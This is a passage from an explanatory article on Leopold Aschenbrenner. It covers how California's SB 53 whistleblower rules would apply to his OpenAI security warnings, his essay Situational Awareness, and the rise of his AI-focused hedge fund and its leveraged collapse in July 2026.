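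The memo's subject is the hardest part to fit within SB 53's protections. One route to protection requires reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. An employee warning about theft of the weights would therefore have to explain how the theft could lead to one of those outcomes.

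The other route is to report a violation of SB 53. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. An employee who found that the actual protections fell short of the published ones could report that without having to predict a catastrophe. This route would suit the part of Aschenbrenner's memo about weights better than the part about algorithmic secrets, which the requirement does not mention.

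If the same events happened now, he would have a decent argument that the warning for going to the board was illegal retaliation, and that OpenAI could not use it as a reason to fire him rather than warn him again. But SB 53 would not stop OpenAI from firing him solely for sharing the brainstorming document with outside researchers, who are not among the recipients the law lists.

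## The essay, its dedication to Sutskever, and the investment fund

Aschenbrenner published his 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, in June 2024, about two months after OpenAI fired him. Many of its ideas were older. A former OpenAI employee told Goldman about a talk at a company-wide meeting in which Aschenbrenner previewed themes he later published. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said he had once thought about AGI mostly in economic models and abstractions, but that "since at least last year" he could picture the cluster that would train it and the people who would build it. That dates his outlook to at least 2023, the year he wrote the security memo and the brainstorming document.

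In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) argues that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible" if computing power and algorithms keep improving at their recent pace. AGIs could then do AI research themselves, make a decade of progress in a year or less, and produce superintelligence before 2030. He also expects companies to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and the US government to start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

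The chapters cover much of what had got Aschenbrenner into trouble. One is about the labs' poor security, the subject of his memo. Another is about the government project, which OpenAI had complained about him discussing with outsiders. A longtime AI governance expert told Goldman that the ideas were already common wisdom inside the leading labs, and that Aschenbrenner's achievement was to package them for everyone else.

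Publishing the essay was in tension with its warning that American labs were handing the key secrets of AGI to the Chinese Communist Party, since the Chinese government could read it too. On the front page, Aschenbrenner states that he used only public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. If so, he gave away no OpenAI secrets, although "gossip" is a vague term and OpenAI had just accused him of leaking. The disclaimer also doesn't address the risk that the essay would persuade China to try harder. But he thought only a few hundred people understood what was coming, and warning everyone else in private would have been hard.

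### The dedication

The essay's front page ends with "Dedicated to Ilya Sutskever", without explanation. Just above, Aschenbrenner thanks Sutskever, Leike and several others for "formative discussions". He separately thanks the friends who commented on drafts but doesn't name them, so it isn't clear whether Sutskever read the essay before it came out.

Sutskever had led Aschenbrenner's team and backed his promotion, and Aschenbrenner told Patel that Sutskever's departure was "incredibly tragic for OpenAI". The only evidence of Sutskever's opinion of Aschenbrenner is the praise from the promotion case, which Aschenbrenner quoted from memory and which was about his work at OpenAI, not the essay. Goldman interviewed more than a dozen of Aschenbrenner's friends, former colleagues and acquaintances, as well as investors, but her profile contains no comment from Sutskever on the essay or the dedication.

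An author can dedicate a work to someone without their agreement. The two men also seem to disagree on at least one large point. Aschenbrenner wrote that "no startup can handle superintelligence", but Sutskever founded a startup to build it after leaving OpenAI.

### The fund he pitched to Patel

The essay's front page doesn't mention that Aschenbrenner was starting an investment firm, but he didn't keep it secret. He discussed it on the podcast that same month, and Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) introduced him as the founder of a firm focused on AGI. According to *Situational Awareness LP* (kiankyars, 2026), a blog post that goes through the firm's regulatory filings, his website named the main backers as Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross.

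Aschenbrenner wanted the firm to give him freedom to speak openly, but he also told Patel that there was a lot of money to be made, perhaps 100 times the original investment, and that capital would matter greatly in the years after AGI. He also hoped to advise important people, and called the firm "a brain trust on AI". Patel brought up Peter Thiel's fund, which someone had described as a think tank inside a hedge fund. Aschenbrenner said he wanted to build that, but acknowledged that Thiel's fund "blew up" and was perhaps too theoretical. He later hired Carl Shulman, an AI forecaster who once worked at Thiel's Clarium Capital, as director of research.

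The plan was to buy different investments at different stages of AI's spread through the economy. Nvidia, which designs AI chips, came first because AI already made up a large share of its business, so another doubling of AI spending would transform its revenue. AI had been only a few percent of sales for TSMC, which manufactures the chips. As that share grew, TSMC would become attractive to buy, followed by memory makers, power companies and eventually very large companies like Google.

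He expected to bet against bonds much later. In a very fast-growing economy, companies would borrow heavily to build data centres and robot factories, and people who expected to be much richer soon would see less reason to save. Both would push interest rates up. The Euler equation describes the effect on saving. In its simplest form, the real interest rate is r = ρ + θg, where g is the growth rate of consumption, ρ is people's impatience, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable to people as they get richer.

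Suppose ρ is 1% and θ is 2. The real interest rate is then 5% when growth is 2%, and 21% when growth is 10%. A share whose dividends grow at the rate g is worth its next dividend divided by r − g, so if growth rose from 2% to 10%, its price would fall from about 33 times the dividend to about 9 times. This result depends on θ being above 1, which Aschenbrenner assumed when he said that the interest-rate effect would outweigh the growth effect and pull shares down.

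Patel asked why markets hadn't already priced this in. Aschenbrenner said he had once believed markets were efficient, but now thought some groups of smart people, such as those in San Francisco, could see parts of the future before everyone else. He compared AGI to COVID, which a similar group had seen coming and made money from by betting against the market.

Patel also asked about investors who are right about a technology but get the timing wrong. Aschenbrenner replied, "Not blowing up is task number one and two." He said the firm would have to survive being wrong several times, for example if AI stagnated for a year, and be very careful about its overall risk.

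### Conviction or sales pitch?

Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher and a friend of Aschenbrenner's, told Goldman that the fund was a "theory of change". Aschenbrenner would get people in finance to listen to him by backing his forecasts with money. The firm's spokesperson said Aschenbrenner had almost all of his net worth in the fund.

Others thought Aschenbrenner had turned the safety community's warnings into a pitch to investors. A former OpenAI governance researcher told Goldman that some people worried about existential risk "basically think he sold out". Another former colleague said Aschenbrenner had either stopped believing the danger was serious or was arguably being disingenuous. A former effective altruism strategist objected that Aschenbrenner's fund had grown so large that it was providing meaningful capital to the race he warned about.

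The charge of insincerity is hard to support, because while at OpenAI he had already argued about security and a government project, to his own detriment. Parts of the essay were also an odd way to attract investors, because a government takeover of AGI could hurt them. He listed nationalisation among the things the fund would have to get right.

Even if Aschenbrenner believed every word of the essay, he still had a conflict of interest, and the strategist's objection still applies. He announced the essay on his blog with the sentence "Virtually nobody is pricing in what's coming in AI". If readers believed him and bought AI shares, people who already owned them would gain.

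Goldman reports that some former colleagues speculated, because it all happened so quickly, that Aschenbrenner had been preparing the launch while still at OpenAI. He had four backers by the time of the interview, a month or two after the dismissal, but he already knew some of them. Goldman writes that Aschenbrenner reportedly met Patrick Collison at a dinner in 2021, and that Friedman got in touch after reading one of his blog posts in 2023. Aschenbrenner had also worked on the ideas for at least a year, which would have helped him write quickly. No evidence has emerged that he approached investors about the fund before April 2024, and he doesn't mention any such approach among the allegations OpenAI made when it fired him.

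### From launch to a 439% gain

Sources date the launch differently. Aschenbrenner was talking about the firm, Situational Awareness, by June 2024. Its website gives September 2024 as the founding date, and kiankyars found that the main US fund filed its first notice of a private offering on 23 September and made its first sale to investors on 1 November. The Information initially described the firm as a backer of startups, in a passage quoted in Caruso's *Quick takes*. By 2025 the firm was mainly buying listed shares. Aschenbrenner told one investor that AGI's effect on the economy would be so large that only the world's most liquid markets could fully capture it.

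In the first half of 2025 the fund returned 47% after fees, while the S&P 500 index of large US companies returned 6%, according to PYMNTS's *Ex-OpenAI Prodigy Turns $1.5B Hedge Fund Into AI Bet*. Graham Duncan, who invests in the fund and advises it, attributed part of its reputation to its trading in January 2025, when a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek frightened investors into selling AI shares. Aschenbrenner and Shulman had been following DeepSeek, thought the market was overreacting, and bought.

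The fund gained far more in 2026. In *“AI股神”致信投资者*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 张 puts the return for the first five months at about 270%. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the return had reached 439% by the end of June. The fund had just eight employees at its peak, four of whom worked on investments.

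Outsiders tried to follow the fund's bets through its 13F filings, the quarterly disclosures of US-listed holdings. These can be very misleading about options, because they list both calls (rights to buy shares at a set price) and puts (rights to sell them at a set price) at the value of the underlying shares, which can be many times what the fund paid. So the $459 million of Intel call options that the fund disclosed in early 2025 doesn't mean it had $459 million at stake. The fund disclosed very large put positions on chip makers in its filing for the first quarter of 2026. Inabinet, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Files Quarterly Investment Disclosure*, noted that many of those chip stocks then rallied, and that nobody outside the fund could tell how much this had cost it.

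### July 2026

The fund had been using leverage, which means investing borrowed money on top of its investors' own. For example, a fund with $100 of capital could borrow $300 and buy $400 of shares. If the shares fell 15%, it would lose $60, or 60% of its capital. It would then have $340 of shares, $300 of debt and $40 of capital. If the shares fell another 15%, it would lose $51 and be unable to repay its lenders in full.

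The lenders won't wait for that and will make a margin call, a demand for more collateral or less debt. To get back to $4 of shares for each $1 of capital, the fund in this example would have to sell $180 of its $340 in shares, at prices that have already dropped. If the fund is large enough, its selling pushes prices down further.

Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Bank of America were among the fund's lenders, and some banks offered to lend it four to five times its capital, according to NDTV's syndicated report *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions*. How much of this credit the fund used is not public. Barclays turned the fund away because the bank was worried about so much exposure to a single sector.

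In July, investors began to worry about the enormous cost of the AI build-out and about higher borrowing costs. *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026) names four of the fund's holdings that plummeted: the memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Sandisk, the fuel-cell company Bloom Energy and the cloud provider Nebius. The fund's bets against software companies such as Adobe lost money at the same time, so they didn't cushion the losses. Days before the crisis, Aschenbrenner had told investors about the 439% gain and invited them to put in more money by 1 August.

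When the margin calls came, the fund agreed overnight from 29 to 30 July to sell most of its listed shares to Citadel, Ken Griffin's investment firm, at a discount of more than 10%. Zuckerman and colleagues report that Citadel took only the part of the portfolio financed with borrowed money. 张 writes that the fund also agreed to sell its stake in Anthropic for $3.5 billion, then backed out on the Thursday morning.

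Aschenbrenner reported a 67% loss for July in a letter to investors seen by Sen and Saini of Reuters. He wrote, "We came closer to permanent capital impairment than is acceptable to us." He took full responsibility, but he also blamed short sellers for targeting his holdings and compared the episode to a bank run. The comparison has some merit because traders who know that a fund has to sell can profit by selling first. Still, he had chosen concentrated, widely watched positions and borrowed against them.

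The veteran hedge fund manager Cliff Asness, asked about the losses in an interview for The Free Press' *How to Lose $35 Billion*, replied, "You never go full Kelly". The Kelly criterion is a formula for the bet size that makes money grow fastest in the long run. Professionals usually bet much less than this amount, because it leads to severe swings and anyone who overestimates their edge will bet too much.

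### How much money did it lose?

Estimates of the July loss range from about $16 billion to $35 billion. Lutz (2026), in *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI*, gives a figure in between. The lowest estimate comes from *一封价值1100亿的道歉信* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on a Chinese business site that applies the 67% loss to the about $24 billion under management at the end of June. Most of the confusion comes from treating different measures as the same.

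| Date | Amount | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Over $1.5 billion | Assets under management | Goldman |
| 10 March 2026 | $1.76 billion | Money that 93 investors had put into the main US fund | kiankyars |
| End of June 2026 | About $24 billion | Assets under management, probably investors' capital including gains | 虎嗅网 |
| Start of July 2026 | $45 billion | Assets, probably including borrowed money | NDTV |
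| 30 July 2026 | About $10 billion | Remaining portfolio, including private holdings | 张 |

A 67% loss would turn $45 billion into about $15 billion, and $24 billion into about $8 billion. The second result is closer to what the fund had left. So the $45 billion was probably gross assets, and the fall from $45 billion to $10 billion includes shares that the fund sold to repay its debts. Those sales weren't losses, except for the discount on the shares. If this reading is right, investors lost closer to $16 billion, much of it gains made that spring.

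The percentages are more consistent with each other. An investor with $100 in the fund at the start of 2026 would have had $539 at the end of June and about $178 at the end of July. Someone who invested $100 at the start of July would have had $33 left at the end of the month.

### Rebuilding

The fund was soon buying again. Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*, reported a new $400 million bet on 6 August. Later that month, Knab (2026), in *Citadel sold 80% of Situational Awareness portfolio gathering huge profits*, reported that Citadel had already resold most of the shares. Hedgeweek, in *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*, reported that by autumn the fund had rebuilt a substantial portfolio of AI shares and options, just before another selloff in October.

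In his July letter, Aschenbrenner promised to run the listed portfolio without leverage "while we draw the lessons from these developments", though some reports that summer gave the impression that he had given up borrowing for good. In mid-November, Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* reported that he was considering a return to leveraged trading.

His next letter, dated 24 November, ran to more than 160 pages and soon leaked. Dina (2026) summarises other outlets' reports of it in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. The fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was up 88.5% for the year to September, which implies a gain of roughly 5% over August and September. It had stopped borrowing and suspended short selling, and it wasn't taking new money. Aschenbrenner expected to short again one day and perhaps to borrow again, at lower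 levels. He wrote that the fund would accept volatility but never "existential risk, even if we are totally wrong", and he was hiring an experienced chief risk officer.

### What the collapse means for the forecasts

Aschenbrenner hasn't changed his mind about AI. In the essay he predicted superintelligence by the end of the decade, and in the November letter he predicted it for 2028, when he expects most of today's companies to be losing their value.

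The July losses are weak evidence against those forecasts. The Decoder points out that the build-out of chips, data centres and power that he predicted is happening, and that leverage forced him to sell just before some of the shares recovered. If he had invested on the same views without borrowing, the fund would have had a terrible month but wouldn't have needed a rescue. The 439% gain was likewise weak evidence for the forecasts, because it depended on borrowed money and on which shares he picked, and he could have made it in a boom that never led to AGI.

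It makes more sense to check the essay's predictions directly, as *Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard* did in mid-2026. This Effective Altruism Forum post judged three of the major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong one was Aschenbrenner's expectation that open-source models would fade, which matters for his argument about keeping ahead of China. These are one person's grades, and 2027, the essay's date for AGI, had not arrived.

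The collapse is much better evidence about his claims as an investor. He told Patel that his firm would have far more situational awareness than New York's money managers. Knowing more about AI may well have helped him choose shares, but it didn't help him judge how much he could safely borrow. Barclays had recognised the danger of lending against a single sector before the margin calls began.
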